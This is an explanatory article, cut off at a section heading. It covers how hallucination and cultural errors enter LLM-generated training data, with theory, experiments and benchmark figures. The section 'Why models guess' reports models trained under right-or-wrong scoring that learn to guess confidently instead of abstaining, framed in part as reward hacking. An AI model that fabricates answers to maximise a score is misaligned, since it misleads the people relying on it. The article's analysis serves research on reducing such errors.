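# Hallucination and cultural unawareness in synthetic text generated by large language models

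## How synthetic text is made, and the two kinds of error in it

A large language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a vast body of text and uses them to produce new text, one word fragment at a time. Training such a model takes more text than developers can easily find, so they increasingly use models they already have to write some of it. Synthetic text is text that a language model writes and a developer uses as training data. Kapania, Ballard and colleagues note in *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025) that OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple and IBM have all either reported using synthetic data or advertised their models as a source of it.

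Synthetic text is sometimes false, an error researchers call hallucination. It also sometimes shows cultural unawareness, meaning that it portrays people in ways they would not recognise. Both errors are hard to notice in well-written text. *Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Settings via Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that all the generated training examples inspected were coherent and grammatical, but some were untrue.

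### Why developers generate text

The most obvious reason to generate synthetic text is a shortage of existing text. Hindi is the third most spoken language in the world, but it is not among the top 20 languages in Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages from which many developers draw their training text. All Indian languages together make up less than 1% of the archive. In response, Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues (2025) generated about 540 billion tokens (word fragments) across ten of those languages in *BhashaKritika*. For low-resource languages, which have little digital text available for training, there may be no realistic alternative to generating it.

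Cost and privacy are also reasons to use synthetic text. In the summer of 2024, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build generative AI systems and 10 specialists in responsible AI, across 14 organisations in the United States. One developer had produced expert-level mathematics and science examples without recruiting any mathematicians or scientists. Another said that the company must delete feedback from real customers after 30 days and handle it under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, but that neither requirement applies to a synthetic version. The interviewees acknowledged that the law on this is unclear.

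Alvarado Garcia, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Disciplinary Practices in the Generation of Text Synthetic Data*, looked for the same reasoning in published research. They started with 756 papers from five leading conferences in AI and computational linguistics, and kept the 52 that describe a process for generating synthetic text. They found that these papers shared the assumption that generated data costs less than collected data, arrives faster and needs less human labour, and so solves scarcity and eases the pressure of privacy rules. They object mainly that such assumptions let researchers skip steps. Of the 52 papers, 47 reused existing datasets, often without asking why the data had been collected. One project took its examples of content that encourages self-harm from a dataset built to distinguish depression from suicidal tendencies. Humans evaluated the output in 32 papers, but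 17 of these gave no basic details about the evaluators. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues call the result "cultural scarcity", a term they borrow from the writer Jérôme Tharaud for the systematic removal or absence of cultural diversity, context and alternative perspectives.

The corpus stops in 2024, and its most common generators were BART and GPT-2, which are far weaker than the models developers use now, so the counts are poor evidence about the quality of current synthetic text. They are better evidence about practitioners' habits, which the interviews suggest have lasted. Most of the practitioners whom Kapania and colleagues interviewed validated their data by "spot-checking" or "eyeballing" it. One of them had asked a model for prompts reflecting a range of social identities and found that every response was about tacos, because a single example mentioning Mexican food had slipped into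 the instructions. Someone scrolling through the file would notice that error, but probably not a wrong date in one record among several million. Generating data with a model saves money on writing it, but the overall saving is much less clear once somebody has to check the data.

### From seed prompt to student model

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns grammar and general knowledge by predicting the next word fragment across an enormous body of text. At this point it still only completes text, as Huang, Yu and colleagues observe in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024). In supervised fine-tuning, developers then train it on prompts paired with desired responses, adjusting its internal numbers so that each response becomes more probable after its prompt. This procedure does not distinguish true responses from false ones, so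 it also makes any false responses in the training data more probable.

When a model supplies those responses, it is the teacher model, and the model that trains on them is the student model. The teacher is usually the larger of the two, though a model can also train on its own output. Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen (2026), in *Polyglot Teachers*, write the arrangement in two lines:

X = T(D)

S = SFT(S₀, X)

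Here D is the seed data, the existing prompts or prompt-response pairs that generation starts from. The teacher T turns D into a synthetic dataset X, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on X turns a base model S₀ into the student S. T generates every response in X, so if T writes a language badly or is wrong about a place, the student's training targets contain those errors.

In *UPDESH*, Chitale, Gumma and colleagues (2025) describe a pipeline of this kind that produced 9.5 million records in 13 Indian languages and English. For reasoning tasks, they took their seed material from existing English datasets, on the view that arithmetic and logic are much the same everywhere. For open-ended writing, they judged translation inadequate and instead used Wikipedia pages in the target languages, along with 26,800 items on festivals, food, architecture and religious practice that they found by following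 Wikipedia's categories down from "Culture of India". Having the teacher write from a source document is called grounding.

Two teacher models then generated the synthetic text. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, translated the English reasoning data. Qwen3-235B, from Alibaba, wrote questions based on the Wikipedia material and answered them.

Because the team could not read millions of records by hand, it filtered them with two automatic tests. A language identifier had to assign at least 75% confidence that the text was in the right language, and the share of repeated words had to stay under a set limit. Most subsets lost less than 2% of their records. The largest loss, 17%, was in translation from English, where the teacher model often wrote Bengali instead of Assamese. The team then fine-tuned two much smaller student models, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4, on the remaining records. These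 generally beat students trained on three earlier multilingual datasets.

Neither test checks whether a record is true. The team also had native speakers rate 2,000 of the generated records, and only 27 of some 10,000 ratings were the lowest mark. That is encouraging, but the sample covers roughly one generated record in a thousand, and the ratings were used to audit the filtered data rather than to filter it further.

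Adding more filters does not necessarily close the gap. Manoj and colleagues checked language, screened out obscene and repetitive material, scored fluency, ran a quality classifier and measured social bias. They discarded between 1.5% and 4.8% of the data, depending on its type. The quality classifier was meant to judge accuracy, among other things, but it learned from labels assigned by another language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and it works from words and short fragments of text. It can learn to recognize sloppy writing, but it has no way to check a fact such as a date against a source.

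### Where the prompts come from

Miranda and colleagues distinguish three methods of generating multilingual training data. In the first, Generate, the teacher model writes a new prompt-response pair based on a few example pairs. In Translate, it translates an English prompt into the target language and answers it in that language. In Respond, the prompt already exists in the target language, sometimes written by a real user, and the teacher model writes only the answer. Real pipelines mix these methods. The reasoning half of UPDESH is translated, while the other half is made with a form of Generate that uses a Wikipedia page in place of the examples.

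The choice affects which errors can occur. Under Generate, the teacher writes both the question and the answer, so a false assumption in the question can carry over into the answer. Translate brings in the circumstances of whoever wrote the English. A question about what to cook for Thanksgiving can be translated into perfect Tamil, but few Tamil speakers have any reason to ask it. Miranda and colleagues list the difficulty of localising such references as a limitation of their translation method. *The Art of Asking* (2025) tries to fix the problem by adapting the prompts to the target language and culture before the teacher answers. It reports that the resulting models produce more natural and culturally grounded output, but still recommends that native speakers inspect samples. Respond avoids the artificial question, but the teacher still writes the answer.

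The best method seems to depend on the language. Miranda and colleagues had three teachers produce 10,000 pairs by each method in German, Arabic and Indonesian, then trained a student on each set. Generate scored highest in German for all three teachers, sometimes narrowly. In Arabic and Indonesian, either Respond or Translate did better, by margins that varied widely with the teacher. Miranda and colleagues suspect that Generate depends on the quality of its seed examples, which tend to be better in German. The score combines the diversity and fluency of the data with the student's benchmark results. It does not count false statements in the data, so the experiment cannot show which method produces the fewest.

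### Hallucination: false, or unfaithful to a source

Hallucination is fluent generated content that is either false or unsupported by the source it was meant to follow. Huang and colleagues call the first form factuality hallucination and the second faithfulness hallucination, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the same division. Crediting Thomas Edison with the telephone is a factuality error, as is blaming the building of the Eiffel Tower for the extinction of the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. Huang and colleagues illustrate a faithfulness error with a passage that places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa and a summary that places it in the mountain ranges. They also count ignoring the user's instruction as a failure of faithfulness, along with self-contradiction, such as a solution that reaches 2x = 8 and concludes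 that x = 3.

Text can contain one form of hallucination without the other. For example, if a Wikipedia page gives the wrong founding year for a town, a teacher model that copies the year makes a factual error but stays faithful to the source. If the model silently corrects the year, its text is accurate but no longer faithful to the page.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model reads a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When a user asks where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but a researcher who works on general question answering would not, because it is true.

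Their solution is to make the standard explicit. Split the output into atomic claims, meaning single statements that can be checked on their own. Choose a reference world W, which might be a document, a database or the actual world, and a policy P for cases where sources conflict. Then an output y, given in response to an input x, hallucinates exactly when at least one of its claims c is false by that standard:

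y hallucinates ⇔ there is a claim c in C(y) with T(x, c) = false

C(y) is the set of atomic claims in y, and T (here a truth function under W and P, not the teacher) returns true, false or unknown. An "unknown" does not count as a hallucination. On this point the definition is narrower than the one Huang and colleagues use, which includes statements that nobody can verify. The wider definition is safer for training data, because a student learns an unsupported sentence the same way as a supported one, and in a grounded pipeline the source document may be the only thing anybody could have checked it against.

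### Cultural unawareness

Cultural unawareness is a model's failure to represent a group's practices, norms, language or surroundings as its members would recognise them. A cultural error is one instance of this in a text. For *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) asked people across India to mark what was wrong with generated stories about their own regions, and sorted the complaints into seven categories. One reader objected to a story that described khakhra, a Gujarati snack, as a freshly cooked breakfast, because people normally eat it ready-made.

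Insiders judge what counts as a cultural error, and they disagree. Bhagat and colleagues note that what one participant marked as inaccurate, another might read differently, so they resolved differences by discussion when building their categories and did not calculate a rate of agreement. Cultural error is therefore less clear-cut than a false date, but it is not arbitrary, because one can find out, for example, whether people in Gujarat cook khakhra fresh for breakfast.

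Toxicity is a separate problem, since an inoffensive text can still describe a culture's wedding customs incorrectly. The UPDESH evaluation partly supports this distinction. Chitale and colleagues compared native speakers' ratings with those of an LLM judge, a language model prompted to rate text in place of a human. The two agreed closely on toxicity but less well on culturally and linguistically nuanced qualities. Some of the agreement on toxicity was easy to reach because the prompts were harmless and there was probably little toxic text to find. Still, an LLM judge's reliability on toxicity is not a reason to trust its ratings of cultural accuracy.

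Cultural unawareness is also different from holding particular values. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, cite evidence that model outputs tend to reflect the values of English-speaking, Protestant-European societies. A model with that leaning might still describe a Tamil wedding correctly, while one whose answers to a values survey match those of Tamil respondents might describe it wrongly. Bhagat and colleagues note that earlier evaluations mostly tested whether models recall cultural knowledge, respect values or follow norms. A model that does well on any of these tests may still write poorly about a culture.

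Researchers most often confuse cultural unawareness with hallucination. Lamba and colleagues list Western bias in training data among the causes of hallucination, and their examples are models that respond to Arabic prompts with ravioli, whiskey and the name Roseanne. These are poor choices for an Arabic-speaking reader, but they are not false. A story about somebody eating ravioli makes no claim that a fact-checker could reject, so a pipeline that treated the problem as hallucination would let it through.

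### Both errors in one record

Suppose a prompt in Malayalam, the main language of the Indian state of Kerala, asks for a short piece for a local school magazine about Onam, the harvest festival that marks the legendary King Mahabali's yearly return. The teacher replies in faultless Malayalam. In English, the invented reply would read:

> Kerala became a state in 1950, and Onam is its best-loved festival. Coconut palms lean over the still backwaters as wooden boats drift home. On the last night the eldest daughter of every house floats a brass key down the river, so that King Mahabali can let himself in.

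The date is only a hallucination. Kerala became a state in 1956, and getting the year wrong doesn't misrepresent anyone's way of life. Bhagat and colleagues would still count it, because their categories of misrepresentation cover plain factual errors about a region's history or geography. Their totals therefore include somewhat more than cultural error in the strict sense.

The palms and boats are only a cultural error. Kerala has plenty of both, so no atomic claim in the sentence is false. But the sentence describes Kerala as a travel brochure would, and its readers are children who live there, some of them in Kochi, a port city with a metro.

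The brass key is an example of both kinds of error. The sentence is false because no such custom exists, and it attributes to Malayali families a ritual they would not recognise. If the prompt had asked for a short story, the key would be part of the plot and harder to call a false claim, but a reader in Kerala would find it just as strange.

Both of UPDESH's automatic tests would pass this record, since the text is in Malayalam and hardly repeats a word.

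## Why language models fabricate content

In the Onam example, the teacher model described a brass key in fluent Malayalam, although no source had given it that detail. Pre-training explains much of this, because it rewards a model for predicting text whether or not the text is true.

### Prediction and calibration

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. It writes by repeatedly drawing a token from these probabilities and appending it to the text, and the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that predicting text and writing it have different requirements. Their example is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. A phone keyboard is useful if it suggests "sandwich" after "tuna", but a model that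 makes up whole sentences like this one will nearly always write false ones, because most combinations of person, food, place and day never happened.

Suppose a text reads "She was born on", and the training data contain nothing about the woman. The best prediction gives each of the 365 dates a probability of about 1/365. To complete the sentence, the model has to pick one date, and it will be wrong about 364 times out of 365. The finished text doesn't show the uncertainty that was in the probabilities.

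A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match real frequencies. With a calibrated forecaster, for example, it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala call a language model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability have, on average, that same probability in naturally occurring text. They define this over meanings instead of tokens because one fact can be worded in many ways. Calibration is a weak requirement, since a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day also meets it.

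Pre-training pushes models towards calibration. It minimises a loss, the average of −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability that the model gives to a piece of training text x. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if a model puts too much total probability on the statements it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the loss, so training has not yet reached a minimum. If the total is too low, scaling them up would also reduce the loss. The paper also reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam, where the model was well calibrated after pre-training and less so after reinforcement learning. This is supporting evidence at best, because GPT-4 is now an old model and calibration over four options is not the same as calibration over statements.

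### The lower bound

Kalai and Vempala prove that a calibrated model must produce falsehoods at a certain minimum rate, even under ideal conditions. Their result covers arbitrary facts, such as what somebody had for lunch, which no rule would let a reader work out. The model writes without a prompt, in a world that does not change, and they make four assumptions:

- Each training document is an independent sample and contains at most one such fact.
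- Every statement in the training data is true.
- Possible false statements vastly outnumber true ones.
- Once the training data are fixed, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and has the same expected frequency.

Real training data contain errors, so assuming perfect data makes the model's task easier than it is in practice. The argument depends most on the fourth assumption, called regularity, which is also the easiest to doubt.

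Let p be the distribution of facts in the text that the training data come from, and g the distribution of statements that the model generates. Let U be the set of statements absent from the training data, F the true statements and H the false ones. Since the training data are all true, every false statement is in U. The hallucination rate is therefore the rate of new statements, less the new statements that happen to be true:

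g(H) = g(U) − g(F ∩ U)

The last term is close to zero. Unseen falsehoods vastly outnumber unseen truths, and nothing in the training data distinguishes them, so a new statement is almost certainly false.

A calibrated model gives unseen statements a total probability, g(U), close to their total probability in real text, p(U), which is called the missing mass. Calibration only has to hold on average across statements that the model rates as equally likely, so a little of the missing mass can shift to seen statements with the same rating. The shift is tiny because unseen statements far outnumber seen ones. The hallucination rate is therefore close to p(U) minus the amount by which the model is miscalibrated.

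Nobody can observe the missing mass directly, but a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 estimates it. Take one document out of the training set at random. Its fact is new relative to the remaining documents exactly when it appears nowhere else. The share of training documents whose fact appears exactly once is therefore a good estimate of how often the next document would bring a new fact. Kalai and Vempala call this share the monofact rate, MF. With probability at least 1 − δ, the full bound is:

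g(H) ≥ MF − Mis − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

Mis measures miscalibration on a scale from 0 to 1, e^(−s) is an upper limit on the ratio of true statements to false ones, and n is the number of documents. With a million documents and a million false statements for every true one, the last two terms add up to about 0.65 percentage points at 99% confidence.

The bound cannot be much higher in general. Kalai and Vempala describe a crude model that outputs a random unseen statement with probability MF and otherwise repeats a random fact from its training data. It is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates at a rate of at most MF.

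The bound also depends on the kind of fact. If half of all posts about lunch appear only once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. Book and article titles tend to appear in many places, so the theory gives no reason for a model to invent them. Models have still invented them, often enough that lawyers paid a fine for citing nonexistent cases. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as a possible cause, so their theorem explains only part of the problem. The theorem also does not cover arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule.

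### Judging statements and generating them

The 2024 theorem does not account for prompts or for "I don't know" as an answer. It is also weak for birthdays, because there are only 364 wrong dates for each right one. At 99% confidence, the correction for this ratio is 82 percentage points, which is larger than any plausible monofact rate.

Kalai and colleagues take another route in 2025, through a classification task that they call Is-It-Valid. Half of the examples are valid statements from the training data, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as the classifier: it labels a statement valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They then prove that

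err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − gap

where err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, err_IIV is the share of examples that it misclassifies and |V| is the number of valid statements. The gap is a measure of miscalibration, namely the difference between the model and the training data in the total probability of statements above the threshold.

In the proof, suppose first that a tenth of all errors pass as valid. Each of these has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up more than a tenth of what the model generates. Errors are half of the classification examples, so the ones that pass are only a twentieth of those examples, which gives the factor of 2. If the model instead rejects some valid statements, real text has some of its probability below the threshold, and a calibrated model must put about as much there. Valid statements below the threshold can have a total probability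 of at most |V|/|E|, so errors take up the rest.

Anything that makes it hard to judge whether an output is valid therefore also makes a model generate errors. One cause is facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Another is a model poorly suited to the task. In 2025 DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled out the word and found one. Errors in the training text and unusual questions also raise the error rate.

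For arbitrary facts, the 2025 version replaces the monofact rate with the singleton rate, sr. This is the number of prompts that appear exactly once in the training data with a real answer, divided by the number of training examples, N. With at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − gap

where |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any prompt has. For birthdays that is 364, so the correction shrinks from 82 percentage points to about half a point.

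### One hundred thousand biographies

If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model, one fresh from pre-training, to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Suppose a developer has such a model write 100,000 short biographies, each with a date of birth, and chooses the subjects in proportion to how often they appear in the training text. By this estimate, at least about 20,000 of the biographies would contain a false date.

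The guaranteed minimum is lower, even for a perfectly calibrated model. With 100 million birthday statements in the training data, the corrections subtract about 2 percentage points, leaving at least 18,000 false dates. With one million statements, they subtract more than 12 points, and the minimum falls to about 7,700.

The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. Out of a million birthday statements, 200,000 might concern people who appear only once in the data, while the other 800,000 concern 10,000 celebrities. About 95% of the people would then appear only once. The model may have memorised those people's birthdays, so the expected errors are mainly about people missing from the data. The share of statements about people who appear once indicates how often those missing people will come up.

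Suppose 100,000 biographies each state five arbitrary facts, such as a birthday, and each fact has a 20% error rate. If the same obscure people account for all the errors, 20,000 biographies contain five falsehoods each. If the errors are independent, about 67,000 biographies contain at least one. Kalai and colleagues count a response with any falsehood as an error, so by their measure the second dataset's error rate is more than three times as high, but a student model would train on 100,000 false statements in either case.

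### Experiments with rare facts

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each model trained on 10,000 film records, listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and then generated 10,000 new records. As the share of facts that appeared only once (the monofact rate) rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. A hallucination rate of half the monofact rate is consistent with the bound, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

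Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, early transformer models, on synthetic biographies. Models trained on fewer one-off facts again hallucinated less. Late in the training of the smaller T5 model, they deliberately damaged its calibration by repeating 5% of the examples ten times, and hallucination fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. Without the repetition, accuracy kept improving slowly, but hallucination remained higher.

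The method did not transfer fully to the GPT-2 models, where late repetition increased hallucination and early repetition reduced it by only 8–10%. These models are tiny by current standards and the facts follow templates, so the experiments are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may favour the repeated examples when it writes freely, which would be a serious drawback for a developer who wants varied training data.

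Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that abandoning calibration would not remove hallucination, even if damaging it can help. They say that a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. Suppose that at most K statements are true and that |U| are unseen. Keeping the assumptions that truths are rare and that unseen statements are equally likely to be true, they prove that an innovating model hallucinates with probability at least 1 − K/|U|, whether or not it is calibrated.

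By itself this is a weak result, since most language models give every string some probability, however small. Their result about rates has more force:

g(H) ≥ g(U) × (1 − K/(δ|U|)), with probability at least 1 − δ

If there are a thousand unseen statements for every true one, there is a 95% chance that at least 98% of a model's new output is false. The formula does not include the size of the training set, so more data helps only if it leads the model to produce less new output.

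Das and Srivastava tested the idea on simple models that predict each word from the previous one to six words, trained on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of output that was new closely tracked the share that a human and four language models rejected. However, the judges assessed whether a text could be a review, not whether it was true, so the experiment provides little evidence about factual error.

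### What the bounds do not show

The title of the 2024 paper suggests a stronger conclusion than its proof supports, since the theorem does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know". This system never hallucinates, and it escapes the bound because it is badly calibrated as a model of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. A model that abstained on every unfamiliar person in the example above would produce 80,000 biographies with a correct date and 20,000 with none.

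The bounds are also not evidence against grounding. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must contradict a document it is given, because a developer who can check the output against the document can discard the mistakes.

The regularity assumption is also open to challenge. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) observe that it makes all unseen statements about equally unlikely to be true, which rules out true discoveries almost by definition. In science, some untested guesses are much better than others, so the researchers add a group of plausible statements, each with a moderate chance of being true. If that chance is one half, a model that draws on this group should produce one discovery for every hallucination. The researchers fine-tuned models on materials science and genomics data,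 and the models whose data contained more one-off facts recovered more results that postdated their training.

The same reasoning applies to ordinary facts. A model that guesses someone from Kerala speaks Malayalam will usually be right, even if no document records it. Where such patterns exist, the bounds overstate the error rate. They fit best where a fact is arbitrary and the model has nothing to infer it from.

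### Why models guess

Language models rarely abstain from answering, even though they can. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and instructed it to answer only if the date was known. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues blame fabrication on the way developers score models after pre-training. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a random guess at a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine used right-or-wrong scoring and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave at most partial credit for it. Access to a search engine does not change the incentive, because guessing still scores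 better than abstaining when the search fails.

They propose adding a confidence threshold t to the instructions of existing tests and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 0.9, a mistake loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 90%. A peer-reviewed version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), appeared in *Nature* in May.

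The argument about scoring is sound, but it shows only what a score-maximising model would do, not how much of today's hallucination comes from scoring. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the incentive to guess as causes, but do not separate their effects empirically.

Training experiments provide more direct evidence of this incentive. *KARL* (2026) describes a model that received one point for each correct answer and zero otherwise. Its accuracy rose, but it stopped abstaining entirely and hallucinated at a high rate. With fixed rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, the model instead abstained too much early in training and never recovered. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining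 cut wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. Developers can evidently change how often a model guesses by adjusting these rewards, but the results are sensitive to the values they choose.

### How one error leads to others

One false statement can also lead to others, because each token a model generates depends on the text before it. During pre-training, that text comes from the training data, but during generation it includes the model's own output and any mistakes in it. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. A model that has credited an invention to the wrong engineer may go on to add details that fit the mistake, such as the engineer's employer and the city of the first demonstration.

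In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) tested whether correcting the first error prevents the errors that follow. They asked three models (GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6-27B and ALLaM-2-7B) 200 questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. They kept 111 of the 600 responses, in which the model committed to a wrong fact and then built at least one more claim on it. They cut each answer off at the error, inserted the correct fact and had the model continue. Two annotators, without knowing which version they were reading, counted the later claims that the reference contradicted or did not support.

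The repair cut the share of answers with a later error from 92.5% to 48.1%, and the average number of faulty claims from 1.70 to 0.75. The continuations were about as long as before, so the drop did not come from the models writing less. The models had not corrected themselves in any of the original answers.

Two controls count against the explanation that the models could recall the truth but were stuck with their own first mistake. When Sadi and colleagues asked each question again on its own, the models answered correctly in only 2 of 111 cases. Inserting a different wrong fact also worked about as well as inserting the correct one. Among the 97 answers where the model continued after both insertions, 54.6% had no later errors with the correct fact and 60.8% had none with the wrong one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

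Whether the inserted fact was true therefore made no detectable difference. Sadi and colleagues suggest that any substitution may interrupt the elaboration, or that some of the later claims were fabricated independently of the wrong fact and a fresh continuation happens to repeat them less often. Selection probably contributes too. They chose answers in which a wrong fact had led to further claims, so new continuations would tend to look better whatever fact came first. The questions were also obscure, whereas earlier research they cite used facts that models had learned, and found that models followed an early mistake with supporting claims that they labeled false when asked about them separately.

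Correcting the first false statement in a record and letting the teacher model finish still leaves an error in 48.1% of cases. For anyone who cleans synthetic text, this remaining error rate matters more than the improvement.

False statements can also come from the text that a model is given. In a separate experiment, Sadi and colleagues hid a false statement in a 31-line passage and told the models to answer only from the passage. Pythia-2.8B, a small transformer, repeated the falsehood on 264 of 279 items that it had answered correctly without the passage. The model was following its instructions, and developers want this behavior from grounding, but it means that an error in the source document will usually end up in the synthetic text.

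### Why generating data makes it worse

The theorems assume that a model's prompts resemble its training text. Kalai and Vempala expect more hallucination when the prompts differ from that text, and Kalai and colleagues agree. Developers who generate synthetic data break this assumption on purpose, because a dataset that covers only familiar subjects adds little to what the student model can learn elsewhere.

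Removing duplicates alone can change the rate. Suppose that, of the 100,000 biographies above, the 80,000 with correct dates cover 20,000 well-known people, while the 20,000 with false dates each cover a different person outside that group. If a developer keeps one biography per person, 40,000 remain, and the share with false dates rises from 20% to 50% even though the teacher is no worse.

Generation prompts also tend to rule out the answer "I don't know", which is the one escape from the bounds. If a pipeline needs a date of birth in every record, its developer may well treat that answer as a failure and rerun the prompt until a date appears. This recreates the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues object to while the training data for the next model are being written.

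Developers cannot always get more varied output by tolerating more errors. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies an abstract version of the problem, in which an algorithm sees examples from an unknown language and must produce new ones. For some collections of languages, no algorithm can get below a certain error rate, even by narrowing its output, or exceed a certain breadth, even by making more errors.

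In a low-resource setting, a developer may ask a teacher model for more facts than its training text contains. Suppose the developer wants fifty harvest customs from one district, and the training text records five. The other forty-five can only be repeats, customs borrowed from somewhere else, or guesses. A custom in which a key floats down the river to let King Mahabali in could be among them.

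## Where false content enters a generated dataset, and how much

A prompt can introduce a false statement into a synthetic dataset before the teacher model writes anything. If a pipeline generates its own questions, some will ask about things that do not exist. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) reports how 17 models handled such questions about programming. Some questions asked for something theoretically impossible, and others concerned plausible things that nobody has made. The largest models sometimes gave answers that resembled real documentation, with details such as a version number, a quotation from a vendor's manual or a troubleshooting table.

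Better models expressed doubt more often, but they sometimes answered anyway. The three models with the lowest hallucination rates hedged first in 29% of their hallucinations, compared with 4% for the two oldest models. If such answers are used to train a student model, its training data includes the invented content as well as the warning.

Developers can plan for bad questions. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Its developers designed 20% of the records around absurd, ambiguous or otherwise unanswerable questions, where the right response is a refusal, a correction or a hedge. They reasoned that a student model trained only on confident answers would learn to answer everything.

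### Answers from memory

When a prompt is sound but includes no source, the teacher model has to rely on its training. Its error rate then depends on how many of the relevant facts it learned and how it responds when it lacks them. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other entities, separates the two. The small open models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the entities correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama declined to answer far more often. A pipeline that reruns a prompt until it gets an answer would lose most of Llama's advantage.

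The error rate also depends on the kind of fact. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), models got 31.7% of numeric and statistical answers wrong on average, but fewer than 9% of answers that were a year, a decade or a historical period. A dataset of crop yields and population figures is therefore riskier than one of the centuries in which temples were built.

Many of the models in these tests are small or old, and the best current ones know much more. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions. A model's score is roughly the percentage it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero. The leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* now lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 54, Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46.

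Fable 5.1 also has the highest accuracy, 68%. Its score of 46 is 22 points lower, which implies that it gets about 22% of the questions wrong and declines or only partly answers about 10%. So when it can't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one about two-thirds of the time. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes the same behaviour in English and Arabic. Two of the three frontier models it tested, and most of the open ones, guessed on almost every question they could not answer correctly. The Jais models usually abstained, so the behaviour is avoidable.

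OpenAI's own figures look much lower. In September 2026 it reported hallucination rates of 2% for GPT-6 Astra and 9.4% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), the announcement had first given 4.2% and 12.2%, and OpenAI kept changing the metric afterwards. Rates of 2% on one test and 22% on another are compatible because the rate depends on the questions. The harder test is probably the better guide for synthetic data, because developers deliberately generate text about obscure subjects.

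### Translation

Translation carries over any false statement in the original and can add new ones. Hindi, for example, counts large numbers in lakh, units of 100,000. A town of 1.5 million people has 15 lakh, so a teacher model that writes "1.5 lakh" gives a tenth of the true population. A language filter like the one in the UPDESH pipeline would miss this error because the Hindi is flawless.

Much of the research on translated training data evaluates whether the data is useful, not whether it is true. *A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages* (Anikina, Cegin and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison on culturally nuanced common-sense reasoning in which data generated by a language model could train a better classifier than machine-translated data. This is a reason to doubt translation as a default, but it does not give a rate of false statements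 for either method.

### Working from a source document

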